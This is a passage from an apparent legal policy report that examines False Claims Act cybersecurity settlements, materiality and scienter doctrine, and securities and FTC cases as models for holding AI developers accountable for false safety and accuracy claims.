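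MORSECORP paid $4.6 million plus interest, and another $198,616 for Berich's legal costs. It accepted responsibility for the facts above but didn't admit that its bills were fraudulent. Its lawyer told Murphy (2025), in *Whistleblower settlement puts defense contractors on high alert*, that the company denied any wrongdoing, had kept the government's data secure and had settled to avoid the cost of litigation.

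Berich sued less than six months after the consultant's report, so he doesn't seem to have delayed to let his reward grow. He later left the company by choice and found another job in cybersecurity. His lawyer, Bruce Judge, said the main challenge was the initiative's newness, because nobody knew whether the department would hold the company accountable. An AI bounty might attract few reports until the government had won its first case, as Ganz and Koch would expect.

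MORSECORP's score rose from −142 to 110 in less than two years, but the lawsuit may not have caused the improvement. The company had hired the consultant before Berich sued, and the consultant had proposed 72 plans to fix the problems. The timing is better evidence that the subpoena made the company correct its score than that it improved the company's security.

### Illumina's product security

Most of these cases are about how contractors protect their own networks, but the Illumina case is about a product the company sold, which makes it closer to a case about an AI model's safeguards.

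Illumina makes machines that read DNA. The Department of Justice's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* says that from February 2016 to September 2023 the company sold federal agencies machines whose software had security vulnerabilities. The government alleged that Illumina knowingly neglected security when it designed, installed and monitored the software, gave its product-security staff too little support, and failed to fix design features that created vulnerabilities. It also alleged that Illumina falsely claimed to follow security standards, including NIST's.

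Erica Lenore, a former director responsible for products already on the market, filed the suit in September 2023. The case involved no data breach, according to IAPP's *When cybersecurity becomes a compliance obligation*. Sidley's *DOJ Reaches $9.8 Million Settlement with Genetic Testing Company Illumina Inc* quotes the government's position that the claims were false whether or not a breach had occurred.

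An AI developer could face similar allegations if it told an agency that it followed a recognised safety standard but gave its safety team too few people to follow it. Such allegations would let a whistleblower challenge more than a single test result, but they would be harder to prove. MORSECORP reported a number, and a consultant calculated a different one by the same method, while the question of whether Illumina's security programme was "adequate" is a matter of judgement, and the two sides' experts might have disagreed about it at trial.

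Illumina settled without admitting liability, so no court decided how bad a product-security programme must be before a claim to follow a standard becomes fraudulent.

### Georgia Tech's disputed score

Critics of AI bounties worry about ambiguous test results. The Georgia Tech case comes closest to this problem because the two sides disagreed about what the score was supposed to measure.

In 2024 the government alleged that a Georgia Tech laboratory that did cyber-defence research for the Pentagon had gone without antivirus software until December 2021. According to the Department of Justice's *United States Files Suit Against the Georgia Institute of Technology*, the university had approved this, against its own policies, to satisfy the professor in charge. The government also alleged that the lab had no security plan until at least February 2020, and that the plan it then adopted left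 out some of its computers.

In December 2020, Georgia Tech gave the Pentagon a cybersecurity score of 98 for the whole campus. The government said the score was false because the campus had no single IT system to score and the 98 described a "fictitious" or "virtual" environment that would never hold the protected information. The university had to submit a score to win the contracts, according to the Department of Justice's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000*.

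AI developers could easily make the same kind of claim. Suppose an engineer tests a model with every filter turned on, and its safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests, but the agency receives a version without some of those filters. The figure is accurate for the version she tested, but it doesn't describe the product the agency bought.

Georgia Tech argued that its contracts were for basic research, which was exempt from some of the security rules. In the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*, the university's research corporation "strictly denies" the allegations. The case settled three years after two members of the university's cybersecurity team sued, before any court had decided whether the score of 98 was false.

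The university's research corporation settled for $875,000, far less than the government's complaint had suggested. According to Report on Research Compliance's *GA Tech ‘Worked Hard to Educate’ DOJ* (2025), the two contracts at issue had paid more than $30 million, and the 99-page complaint used the word "billions" five times. The government did not explain the settlement amount. It may have come to doubt its case, or it may have had trouble showing that the missing software made the research worth less.

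### Who reported

Whistleblowers started eight of the 11 cases in the table. The people who report a company's false statements about its technology are usually those who run it. The jobs of eight of the nine whistleblowers are known. Six worked in security, IT or engineering, and the other two were Illumina's product director and Swiss Automation's quality control manager. In the drug-marketing cases, by contrast, most whistleblowers were sales representatives.

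Most of these whistleblowers were also senior. In Nan and Zheng's model, managers respond to very large bounties by withholding information. But a company can't easily hide the state of its security from its head of security, and an AI developer would have similar trouble hiding test results from its head of safety evaluations.

However, a head of safety who approved the false figure herself might have her reward cut for planning the fraud, and she would probably have more equity to lose than a junior colleague.

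The relators' known shares range from 18% to 23%. In an earlier case, two consulting companies, Guidehouse and Nan McKay, paid $11.3 million over security failures in a system that low-income New Yorkers used to apply for rent assistance. Arnold & Porter's *Two DOJ Priorities in One Settlement* (2024) reports that the relator was a private company and received about 17%. All these shares are within the 15% to 25% that the FCA allows when the government intervenes.

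The rewards vary more in dollars. The median of the seven known payments in the table is $851,000. Only four exceed $557,000, the median annual pay of an Anthropic engineer in Ganz and Koch's figures. If the two Georgia Tech whistleblowers split their share equally, each would have received about $100,000, roughly two months of that engineer's pay.

### What companies paid

The FCA provides for triple damages, but these companies usually settled for about double the government's estimated loss. Half of each payment by MORSECORP, Georgia Tech and LOGZONE was restitution for that loss. Illumina paid about 2.3 times its $4.3 million in restitution.

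If the developer in the invented case settled for double damages, it would pay $8 million instead of roughly $12.5 million. The lie would earn it $6 million, so it would profit on average unless the chance of having to pay was at least 75%, up from 48% at the full amount. The engineer's 18.5% share would also fall, to about $1.5 million. With a 50% chance of success, she could expect $740,000, just over half of the $1.38 million that reporting might cost her.

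The settlements give more reason to hope that a bounty wouldn't be tiny if no harm had happened yet. The government obtained restitution in these cases without alleging that anyone had stolen data, on the theory that it had paid for security it didn't get. LOGZONE's restitution was 37% of the roughly $682,000 it had received under its contracts, while Georgia Tech's was less than 1.5% of what its contracts had paid. The parties negotiated these amounts, so a court might calculate damages differently.

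The same sum can be trivial for one company and serious for another. LOGZONE's total payment was about three-quarters of what it had earned from the contracts. Raytheon's parent company, RTX, had sales of about $80 billion in 2024, so the $8.4 million settlement was less than an hour's revenue. For a frontier AI developer with billions in revenue, bad publicity and the risk of losing future government work would probably matter more than a settlement of this size.

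A company can also inherit a case by buying the business involved, which is why Nightwing shared in Raytheon's settlement. Ingersoll Rand, an industrial manufacturer, bought ILC Dover in June 2024, and the alleged violations dated back to 2018. According to *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government* (Starks, 2026), Ingersoll Rand said it learned of the problem after the purchase and had fixed it by October. Buyers and investors therefore have reason to check a supplier's security before a deal, and a bounty could likewise lead them to check an AI start-up's safety claims.

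### How long the cases took

Court dates are available for four of the whistleblower cases.

| Case | Alleged misconduct began | Relator sued | Settlement | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn State | January 2018 | October 2022 | October 2024 | 6 years 9 months |
| MORSECORP | January 2018 | January 2023 | March 2025 | 7 years 2 months |
| Illumina | February 2016 | September 2023 | July 2025 | 9 years 5 months |
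| Georgia Tech (disputed score only) | December 2020 | July 2022 | September 2025 | 4 years 9 months |

The other settlements were no quicker. Honeywell settled more than six years after the alleged violations began, according to the Department of Justice's *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M* (2026). Raytheon paid about ten years after its alleged violations began in 2015, according to Alston & Bird.

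The four cases took about two years and four months on average from filing to settlement. Except at Georgia Tech, most of the delay came before the suit. Some relators may have waited for their reward to grow, as Depoorter and De Mot would predict, but two had other possible reasons for suing late. Berich joined MORSECORP only in 2021. Penn State's relator had been the lab's chief information officer since 2015, but he had little reason to expect the government to take an interest until the initiative began, a year before he sued.

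Even if a case settled in two years, the developer would probably have replaced the model by then. The settlement might still discourage future false claims, but it would come too late for the agency that bought the model. Cases that begin with an audit may not settle much faster. LOGZONE settled more than two years after the Pentagon's assessors gave it a score of −170.

### What the settlements cannot show

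None of these settlements created a precedent. Hogan Lovells notes that litigation over cybersecurity fraud claims remains rare. One exception is the case against Aerojet Rocketdyne, in which courts ruled on whether the company's security failures were material before it settled for $9 million. Defendants also settle weak cases to avoid a trial, so a payment as small as Georgia Tech's doesn't show whether the claim was false.

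The public cases are also a poor sample of those that whistleblowers bring. Settlements appear in press releases, but suits that the government declines to join and whistleblowers then drop usually don't. The lawyer who represented the whistleblowers in the Georgia Tech and Penn State cases said in 2025 that her firm had more than a dozen similar cases under seal and about as many under investigation. Without knowing how such cases end, nobody can say how often cybersecurity whistleblowers succeed or how many honest contractors were investigated.

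The public cases with scores may also be unusually clear. On a 313-point scale, MORSECORP's reported score was 246 points above the consultant's, and LOGZONE's was 280 points too high. A gap between 99% and 91% is much narrower. Both contractors also had to follow a fixed list of controls that everyone scored by the same method. Unless an AI contract specifies the test as precisely, a developer can argue that the two results measured different things.

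No study yet shows that contractors became more secure, or more honest about their security, because of these cases. The government didn't require Georgia Tech or Penn State to make any improvements as part of their settlements. The Pentagon is introducing a certification programme that adds outside assessments to self-scoring, so if contractors' claims become more accurate, it will be hard to tell whether the lawsuits or the assessments caused the change.

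The Pentagon could partly test whether the threat of a lawsuit has made contractors more honest, using data it already has. It holds the cybersecurity scores contractors gave themselves and, for some of them, the scores its assessors gave. If the gap between the two narrowed after 2021, particularly before contractors had to prepare for outside certification, that would suggest the threat had worked. Researchers would need to account for how the Pentagon chose which contractors to assess, since a shift towards riskier ones could widen the gap even while the industry improved.

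## When a false statement to the government is material

Contractors accused of reporting false cybersecurity scores usually settled before a judge decided whether the score mattered to the agency that paid them. Under the FCA, a false statement is material if it has "a natural tendency to influence" a government payment or is capable of influencing one. The Supreme Court reads this requirement more strictly than its wording suggests. Read literally, it would cover almost any lie in a bid, since some official might have cared about it.

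### The Escobar test

The leading case concerns a mental health clinic in Massachusetts. A couple's daughter died of a seizure after treatment there, according to Justia's *United States, ex rel. Escobar v. Universal Health Services, Inc* (2016). Her parents then learned that the clinic, which Universal Health Services owned, employed unlicensed and unsupervised staff in breach of state rules. They brought a qui tam suit under a theory called implied false certification, arguing that each bill the clinic sent to Medicaid implied that it had followed those rules. The trial judge dismissed the suit because the state had not made the rules conditions of payment.

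The First Circuit reversed that decision. In 2016 the Supreme Court accepted the theory 8 to 0, but it set aside the First Circuit's ruling and told that court to reconsider whether the violations were material. According to SCOTUSblog's *Universal Health Services v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016), the Court held that a company can be liable for staying silent about a violation if its bill makes specific claims about what it provided and the silence makes those claims misleading. The Court also held that liability does not depend on whether the government had expressly labelled the requirement a condition of payment.

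Having widened the theory, the Court narrowed it again through materiality. Justice Thomas called the standard "demanding" and wrote that the Act does not punish ordinary breaches of contract. He gave judges several things to weigh:

- Whether the government made compliance a condition of payment. This is relevant, but an agency can't make a trivial rule material by labelling it. Nor is a label always necessary. A supplier that knows the army sends back guns that don't shoot can't excuse itself because the contract never mentioned shooting.
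- Whether the requirement went to the essence of the bargain. People who pay for therapy are paying for a qualified therapist.
- Whether the breach was minor or insubstantial. Thomas's example was a health contractor that had to buy American-made staplers and used foreign ones.
- What the government did in this case, or in similar ones, when it knew about the breach.

The statute and the test are in some tension, because the statute covers a lie that is merely capable of influencing payment, while Thomas looked to the "likely or actual behavior" of the person who was lied to. A judge can therefore accept that an agency might have refused to pay and still find that the lie was immaterial.

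### When the government knows and pays anyway

An agency's behaviour can count for or against a relator. If a company knows that officials consistently refuse to pay when someone breaks a particular rule, that helps to prove the rule is material. If the government pays a claim in full despite actually knowing that the rule was broken, Thomas considered that "very strong evidence" that the rule is not material. It is also strong evidence against materiality if the government regularly pays claims of the same type despite knowing of such violations, and has given no sign of a change in policy.

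The reasoning is that an agency's conduct is better evidence of what it cares about than standard contract language is. If an agency learns that a malware filter misses nine times as many attacks as the seller promised, and still pays the full invoice without complaint, the promised figure probably didn't matter much to it.

That inference is weaker when the agency has another reason to pay. It may have no other supplier, need the system in an emergency, or be waiting for investigators to finish. None of these reasons would mean the agency was indifferent to the truth when it signed the contract.

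Officials must also know of the violation itself, not just an accusation. When *Escobar* returned to the First Circuit, the court again let the parents' suit proceed, partly because nothing in the complaint showed that Medicaid officials knew of the violations when they paid. This distinction protects relators, whose sealed complaints notify the government of their accusations. If an accusation counted as knowledge, an agency could defeat a relator's case by continuing to pay during the investigation.

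The rule gives companies a reason to be candid with the agency, because a contractor that tells it everything before getting paid has a defence that is hard to beat. But the contractor doesn't have to tell anyone else, so the public may never learn what the agency accepted.

Some state legislators want to limit this defence. Gibson Dunn describes a Minnesota bill from April 2026 that would specify in the state's false claims law that payment despite knowledge of fraud does not settle materiality. *Escobar* already treats such payment as evidence, not an automatic bar, so the bill would mainly stop judges from treating it as conclusive.

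### Aerojet's partial disclosures

Brian Markus was the senior director responsible for cybersecurity compliance at Aerojet Rocketdyne, which makes rocket engines and missile-defence technology. He alleged that the company won contracts from the Pentagon and NASA by misleading them about how far it fell short of their security rules. In July 2015 he refused to sign documents declaring the company compliant and contacted its ethics hotline. The company dismissed him in September, and he sued about six weeks later. In 2018 the government declined to join the suit.

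Aerojet's best argument for dismissing the fraud claims as immaterial was that it had told the agencies it did not comply. In *United States of America ex rel. Brian Markus v. Aerojet Rocketdyne Holdings* (2019), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California held that a partial disclosure was not enough. Markus alleged that the company had left required controls out of its report and picked the data that suited it. One Pentagon official who relied on a letter from Aerojet had thought compliance would be "a relatively simple matter" for the company. If the letter understated the problem, it could have influenced the decision to award a contract.

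The company also pointed out that both agencies kept signing contracts with it after the investigation began. The court replied that a misstatement must be material when the government enters or pays the contract in dispute, and that later contracts may rest on different facts. It gave no weight to the government's refusal to join the suit, because officials can have many reasons for refusing; the government had not joined *Escobar* either.

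Almost any technology contractor could make Aerojet's other two arguments. Aerojet said the contracts were for rockets and missile defence, so cybersecurity was not the essence of the bargain. But without the required controls, it might not have been allowed to handle the technical information the work involved. Aerojet also said the Pentagon had never expected full compliance from the industry and kept easing the rules. The court answered that officials could still care how close a company had come to complying.

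By 2022 Markus had evidence for his allegations. An outside audit in 2014 had found that Aerojet met only five of the 59 controls the Pentagon required. The company then sent several agencies a table showing ten controls in place, and it did not explain the difference to the court. Another set of testers had broken into its network within four hours. In *United States of America ex rel. Brian Markus v. Aerojet Rocketdyne Holdings* (2022), the same court found a genuine dispute about whether the government had "actual knowledge" of the violations, since the government might not have known all the facts. The court left the fraud claim for a jury.

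A jury might still have sided with Aerojet. An official willing to deal with a company that met 17% of the controls might have accepted one that met 8%. Aerojet also showed that the agencies had hired other contractors they knew to be non-compliant, though it had no evidence of how far short those contractors fell.

Markus sued over 18 contracts, but the court excluded 11 of them. The government had awarded six after he filed, and he couldn't prove that the other five contained the security clauses. Of the remaining seven, six included the clauses outright and one incorporated them through a standard Pentagon form. Markus argued that the clauses missing from the five contracts probably appeared in parent contracts or other documents, but he had not produced those documents. A relator who knows a company's security well may know little about its contracts, which other departments usually keep.

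Aerojet settled after the trial started, according to Morrison Foerster's *Aerojet Settles False Claims Act Case* (2022), so no jury decided whether its disclosures were fraudulent. The U.S. Department of Justice had declined to join the suit, but after the settlement it praised the case as an example of how whistleblowers can help enforce cybersecurity rules. That supports the court's view that a refusal to intervene is weak evidence about the merits.

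### Dell's leftover floppy disk controller

Phillip Adams, an independent computer expert, accused Dell of selling the government hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computers with a hidden security flaw, which he called a "Hardware Trojan". The machines had no floppy disk drives, but one of their chips still contained a working floppy disk controller. Adams alleged that an attacker could use such leftover functions to disable the computers. The government declined to join his suit too.

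In *Adams v. Dell Computer Corporation et al* (2020), Judge Thomas Hogan of the federal district court in Washington, D.C., dismissed the suit even though he assumed, as he had to at that stage, that the flaw existed. He also accepted that Adams had plausibly alleged a false certification, because Dell had allegedly warranted that its products were free from defects.

Adams had argued that security was material because federal policies require agencies to protect their computer systems. Hogan responded that Adams had not alleged that Dell itself had to follow the policies, or that its contracts required it to. He also found that the policies required agencies to limit vulnerabilities and fix the ones they found, not to buy only flawless products, and Dell could help them do this even if its computers had this flaw. Hogan thought it "certainly possible" that agencies would have refused to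 buy the computers if they had known about the flaw, but under *Escobar* that possibility was not enough.

Adams's case also suffered because agencies kept buying the computers after he had told federal prosecutors in Texas and others at the Justice Department about the flaw. Hogan would not assume that every agency knew what the prosecutors knew, but he still counted the purchases as some evidence that the flaw was immaterial. This fits poorly with the First Circuit's distinction between an accusation and actual knowledge, since the prosecutors may never have confirmed what Adams told them.

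Adams had also undermined his own case on scienter. He boasted that he had found the flaw "against all odds" with methods he had invented, but also claimed that Dell must have known about it. Hogan saw no reason why Dell's employees would have found something so hard to detect. Bloomberg Law's *Dell Whistleblower Unable to Revive Hardware Vulnerability Suit* (2022) reports that the judge later refused to let Adams amend his complaint because the new version still identified no statement by Dell and did not fix the problems with materiality and scienter.

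### Why the two cases ended differently

| | Aerojet | Dell |
|---|---|---|
| Relator | Senior director for cybersecurity compliance | Outside expert |
| Source of the requirement | Security clauses in seven contracts | General warranties, and policies addressed to agencies |
| What the company told the government | Ten controls were in place | No specific statement identified |
| Evidence that it knew otherwise | An audit that found five | General familiarity with the chips |
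| What the government knew | That the company fell short, but perhaps not by how much | Some Justice Department staff had heard the allegation |
| Outcome | Fraud claim reached trial, then settled | Dismissed |

The difference is that Adams lacked a requirement that bound Dell, a specific false statement about meeting it, and a reason to think anyone at Dell knew the statement was false. The danger posed by the flaws does not explain the difference, because Hogan assumed that Dell's flaw could disable government computers.

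The comparison is imperfect because the two courts belong to different federal circuits and considered different theories of fraud. But *Mateski v. Raytheon* arose in the same circuit as *Aerojet*, and the relator lost. He had alleged general violations of contract terms that the government had called mandatory. The *Aerojet* court distinguished his case because Markus had pointed to particular misrepresentations that helped the company win its contracts. Specific false statements therefore seem to have mattered more than which circuit heard the case.

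Insiders have an advantage here. Adams could test a computer as well as anyone, but he could not see what Dell's staff had told customers or each other.

### What the company believed

Technical rules are often ambiguous, and before 2023 some courts let companies exploit this. Supermarket pharmacies had to report their "usual and customary" drug prices to Medicare and Medicaid. These prices often capped what the programmes would pay. Relators alleged that the chains SuperValu and Safeway reported their full retail prices while many customers paid less through discount schemes. The Seventh Circuit ruled for the companies because a reasonable person could have read the phrase their way. Under this approach, it didn't matter whether the companies had believed their reports were false.

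The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc* (2023). Scienter depends on what the defendant actually thought when it submitted the claim. The Court explained the three kinds of scienter in those terms:

- A company with actual knowledge is aware that its claim is false.
- A deliberately ignorant company is aware of a substantial risk that its claim is false and avoids finding out.
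- A reckless company is conscious of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that its claim is false and submits it anyway.

A company's lawyers therefore can't rescue it by coming up with a reasonable interpretation of the rule after someone sues. If its managers believed at the time that the figure was wrong, their emails matter more than the lawyers' interpretation. The decision also protects companies that make honest mistakes, because a manager who misunderstood an unclear testing standard and didn't suspect she might be wrong did not act knowingly.

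Since few people write down that they are lying, the best evidence that they knew a statement was false is often a warning they received. In *United States ex rel. Sheldon v. Allergan Sales* (2026), the relator accused a drug maker, Forest Laboratories, of overstating the "best price" it gave private buyers. Medicaid uses that price to calculate the rebates a manufacturer owes. Forest allegedly did not add together the discounts it gave on the same drug. If a $100 drug carried discounts of $10 and $15, for example, the price would be $75 after both discounts, but $85 if Forest counted only the larger one.

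A trial judge had dismissed the suit for lack of scienter, but the Fourth Circuit reversed. According to Gibson Dunn, Forest had written to ask the Medicare and Medicaid agency to change a rule's wording so that companies would not have to combine discounts. The agency declined, then allegedly issued guidance stressing that they did have to. The court could infer from this that Forest knew its prices might be false, or at least recklessly disregarded the risk. That inference is enough for the suit to proceed, but Forest could still persuade a jury that it honestly disagreed with the agency.

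An internal warning could serve the same purpose if it reaches the right person. In the *Dell* ruling, Hogan followed his circuit's rule that a relator can't prove scienter by combining what different employees know. If an engineer knows the test result and a salesperson knows what the bid says, the company does not necessarily know that the bid is false. Adams argued that Dell kept its technical and sales staff apart on purpose, but Hogan thought this separation was "both common and expected". A relator can still prove scienter by showing that the company's structure was reckless, or that one person knew both facts. It is much easier to show that one person knew both if an engineer emailed a contradictory test result to the manager signing the bid.

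### Promises and statements of fact

Companies and public bodies often promise to follow a rule without stating that they already do. Such a promise is much harder to attack as a false certification, as *United States ex rel. Lynn v. City of Detroit* (2026) shows. Detroit received federal money to provide transport for disabled people. Federal rules called for a 30-minute pickup window when measuring punctuality, but the city's contractor allegedly used 40 minutes in its performance reports, which would make late vehicles look punctual. The relators claimed that this made the city's annual certifications of compliance fraudulent.

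The certifications stated that the city "agrees to comply" with federal requirements. The Sixth Circuit treated this as a promise about the future and ruled for Detroit. A promise isn't false just because someone later breaks it. The certifications from 2019 did use the present tense, but this could not help the relators because the alleged violations happened earlier.

Without this distinction, every broken promise would be a false claim, and any contractor that missed a deadline could owe triple damages. The drawback is that a company can promise a great deal and certify very little. If a company says "We will test every version before release" and then skips a test, it has not made a false certification. It has made one if it says "We tested this version on March 3" when nobody ran the test, provided the other elements of the claim are present.

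A promise can still be fraudulent if the company never meant to keep it. Making a promise implies a present intention to keep it, and a company can lie about that intention. Lawyers call this promissory fraud, or fraud in the inducement. Markus relied on this theory against Aerojet. In the Ninth Circuit, the promise must be false when made, and careless mistakes or differences of interpretation don't count. But if a company won its contract through such fraud, every later bill under that contract can be a false claim, even if the bill itself contains no lie.

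Intent is hard to prove. A memo from before the signing in which managers decided not to pay for the promised tests would help, as would a record showing that the company knew it lacked the equipment to run them. If the company planned and budgeted for a test but later cancelled it, that would suggest it meant to keep its promise when it signed. Courts also don't all accept promissory fraud on the same terms. The Sixth Circuit noted in *Lynn* that it had never endorsed the theory under the FCA, and that the relators had not properly raised it in any case.

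### Fraud without a financial loss

A contractor caught lying may reply that the government got what it paid for. The Supreme Court rejected a version of this defence in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), a criminal wire fraud case. A painting company had won work on a bridge and a railway station in Philadelphia after promising to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business, which was only a front that passed on orders from the real suppliers. The painting was satisfactory, and the defendants argued that they had not committed fraud because they had not meant to cause the state a financial loss.

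The Court held that using a material lie to get someone to pay is fraud even if the defendant does not intend to leave the victim worse off. The ruling makes materiality more important, as one of the main limits on what counts as fraud. Justice Thomas agreed with the result but doubted that the promise about suppliers was material to a contract for painting.

*Kousisis* interprets a criminal statute, so it does not directly change the FCA, which already allows penalties without damages. But the decision allows a wire fraud prosecution when a company lies to win a contract and then delivers a product that causes no measurable loss.

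The size of the loss still matters in a civil suit. In *Aerojet*, Markus asked for $19 billion, three times the total of all the invoices the government had paid under the contracts, as if the rockets had been worthless. Aerojet said the damages were zero because the government had received what it ordered. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California found that the record supported neither figure and left the amount to a jury. The company settled for $9 million, about 0.14% of the invoice total.

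Markus also had to show that the alleged fraud caused the government to sign. The court thought a jury could find that, with full disclosure, the agencies might have refused the contracts or paid less. A contract that sets a lower price for a lower result would make this easier to prove and give the jury a figure for the loss.

### How to write a requirement that is plainly material

Suppose an agency rents a malware filter for $100,000 a month. If the contract requires only "industry-leading protection", a relator would be in much the same position as Adams. The agency could instead require the vendor to report on each invoice what percentage of a fixed set of attacks the current version blocked that month, using a method set out in the contract. The agency would pay the full price for 95% or more and $80,000 for anything lower.

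If the supplier measured 90% and reported 97%, the lie would raise the invoice by $20,000, which would establish that it was material. The invoice would also state a past result, so the supplier couldn't defend it as a mere promise about the future. Specifying the method in advance would avoid a dispute like Georgia Tech's with the government over what its score was supposed to measure.

The contract should also require the supplier to hand over all its results, including the bad ones, and to correct a figure that a later test contradicts. Because Aerojet had told the agencies part of the truth, it could argue that they already knew it was non-compliant. A duty to disclose everything would make an omission a breach in itself and leave a record of what officials knew when they paid.

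Well-drafted terms don't help an agency that ignores them. If the agency learns that the filter blocks only 90% of attacks but keeps paying the full $100,000 a month without objecting, a judge may conclude that the 95% threshold never mattered. An agency that can't do without the filter should still take the $20,000 reduction, or at least record its objection and its reason for paying in full.

Congress can do more than an agency because it can change the legal standard itself. It could provide that a false result in a required test report is always material, whatever officials did after learning it was false. It could also penalize the false report directly, so that a relator would not have to connect the report to a payment. Either rule should cover only a short list of important tests, or companies could face fraud suits over errors as trivial as the use of foreign staplers in Thomas's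 example.

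## When safety claims mislead investors and consumers

The *Escobar* materiality test for government contracts does not apply to most safety claims made to the public. These claims may still break securities law if they mislead investors, or consumer-protection law if they mislead customers. Each law has its own materiality test, and both are easier to meet than *Escobar*.

### What matters to an investor

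In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court defined which facts are material to investors. The case concerned what a company had left out when it asked shareholders to approve a sale of its assets. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote, meaning that it would significantly alter the "total mix" of available information. The Court rejected a looser test, which covered any fact a shareholder *might* find important, because companies would protect themselves by burying shareholders in trivia.

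*Basic v. Levinson* (1988) extended the test to people buying and selling shares. Basic, which made materials for steel furnaces, had falsely denied in public that it was in merger talks. Nobody could know at the time whether the merger would happen, so the Court told judges to weigh the probability of an uncertain event against its magnitude.

That approach suits AI safety better than the FCA's damages formula, which yields little when a catastrophe is possible but has not happened. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion publishes a false safeguard figure that conceals a 2% chance of an incident that would halve its value. The expected loss is $10 billion, or 1% of the company's value. *Basic* sets no numerical threshold. An investor could reasonably want to know about a risk of that size, but the 2% probability would be hard to prove.

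### Slogans and specific claims

Courts dismiss many investor suits because the challenged statement was puffery, a claim too vague or boastful for a reasonable person to rely on. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), the Second Circuit found that a health insurer's general statements about its commitment to integrity and its compliance policies were puffery. A court would probably say the same of "Safety is at the heart of our models," but not of "our safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests."

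Two disasters in April 2010 led to rulings on statements between those extremes. An explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine killed 29 people, and BP's Deepwater Horizon disaster killed 11.

Massey had told investors that safety came first and had published a low rate of accidents that caused miners to miss work. Investors sued, alleging that the true rate was higher. Massey called its statements puffery, but in 2012 Judge Irene Berger let the suit proceed. The company had been stressing its safety record since 2006, when a fire killed two miners at another of its sites, so investors had reason to take the subject seriously. The case settled for $265 million.

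In the BP case, Judge Keith Ellison dismissed claims over many of the company's statements but let others go forward, including some about its new safety management system. Investors alleged that BP had promoted the system without revealing that it did not cover rigs owned by contractors, which included Deepwater Horizon. A description of a safety programme can therefore mislead if it leaves out where the programme doesn't apply, even if it contains no numbers.

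BP's clearest misstatement was telling investors after the Deepwater Horizon explosion that the well was leaking about 5,000 barrels of oil a day. Some of its internal estimates were as high as 146,000, and government scientists later put the flow at more than 50,000. BP settled with the SEC in 2012 for $525 million.

The investors who had bought shares before the explosion had more trouble. They argued that BP had hidden the risk of a disaster, and they wanted to sue as a class to recover their losses from the fall in the share price. In *Ludlow v. BP* (2015), the Fifth Circuit refused to let them, because some might have bought the shares even if they had known the true risk. Shareholders misled about the risk of a rare AI catastrophe could face the same objection, but the SEC doesn't have to prove that any investor relied on a statement or lost money.

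### SolarWinds' security statement

The SEC's case against SolarWinds, a software company, is the closest precedent for a false safeguard claim on a website. Hackers hid malicious code in an update to the company's network-management software, and up to 18,000 customers installed it before SolarWinds disclosed the attack in December 2020. In 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown.

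SolarWinds posted a "Security Statement" in which it told customers that it used strong passwords and strictly limited access to sensitive systems. The SEC alleged that internal assessments and messages showed the company routinely failed to do either.

In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case, including the claims over press releases, blog posts and podcasts, which he considered puffery. He let the fraud claim over the Security Statement proceed. SolarWinds argued that it had written the statement for customers, not investors, but investors could also read it on a public website. The judge also found enough evidence of scienter for the claim to continue, since Brown had allegedly promoted the statement while knowing about the failures. This avoided the problem in *Dell*, where no single employee was shown to know both what the company claimed and what was true.

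The ruling decided only that the allegations, if true, could amount to fraud. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, before trial, and cannot bring it again. The agency said its decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. SolarWinds and Brown paid nothing, so a whistleblower who had supplied the evidence would have received no award.

### What matters to a consumer

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choice or use of a product. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims about safety are material. When a company aims its product at a particular group, such as hospitals, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would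 understand the claim.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company knew its claim was false, or that anyone suffered harm. Companies must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it, and a company that says "tests show 99%" must have tests with that result. A developer could therefore break the law by publishing a figure it had never properly tested, even if the figure later turned out to be right.

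The FTC leaves obvious puffery alone, but a hedged claim can still mislead. In 2012 the agency published a study of a window advertisement that promised to cut energy bills by "up to 47%". Many people who saw it expected to save the full 47%. A claim like "may block up to 99%" might have been safe under the old patent-marking law, but it would be riskier with the FTC.

### Four cases about AI accuracy

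Regulators have already applied these rules to exaggerated claims about AI products. The FTC brought the first three cases below, and Texas settled the fourth under its own consumer law.

| Company and date | Claim | What the regulator alleged | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolv, November 2024 | AI scanners detect all weapons and ignore harmless items | Scanners missed a seven-inch knife later used in a school stabbing; a more sensitive setting gave 50% false alarms | No unsupported claims; some schools could cancel their contracts |
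| IntelliVision, December 2024 | Facial recognition free of racial and gender bias, trained on millions of faces | Training images came from about 100,000 people; no adequate evidence on bias | No claims about accuracy or bias without reliable testing |
| Workado, April 2025 | Detector identifies AI-written text with 98% accuracy | 53% accuracy on general writing; the model had been trained mainly on academic text | No unsupported claims; notice to customers |
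| Pieces Technologies, September 2024 | "Severe hallucination rate" below 0.001% in summaries of patients' records | The figure was probably inaccurate | Must explain how it calculates such figures or hire an independent auditor; must warn customers of harmful uses |

All four companies settled, so no court tested the evidence, and Pieces denied wrongdoing.

The Workado case most resembles the gap between 99% and 91%. Workado's detector might have done well on academic essays, but the company sold it for writing of all kinds. As in the Georgia Tech case, the main problem was that the test did not match the use.

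Pieces' figure of 0.001% means one severe error per 100,000 summaries. To be 95% confident that the true rate was no higher, the company would have needed to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. The rate also depends on how "severe" is defined, so a duty to disclose the method may be more useful than a ban on false figures.

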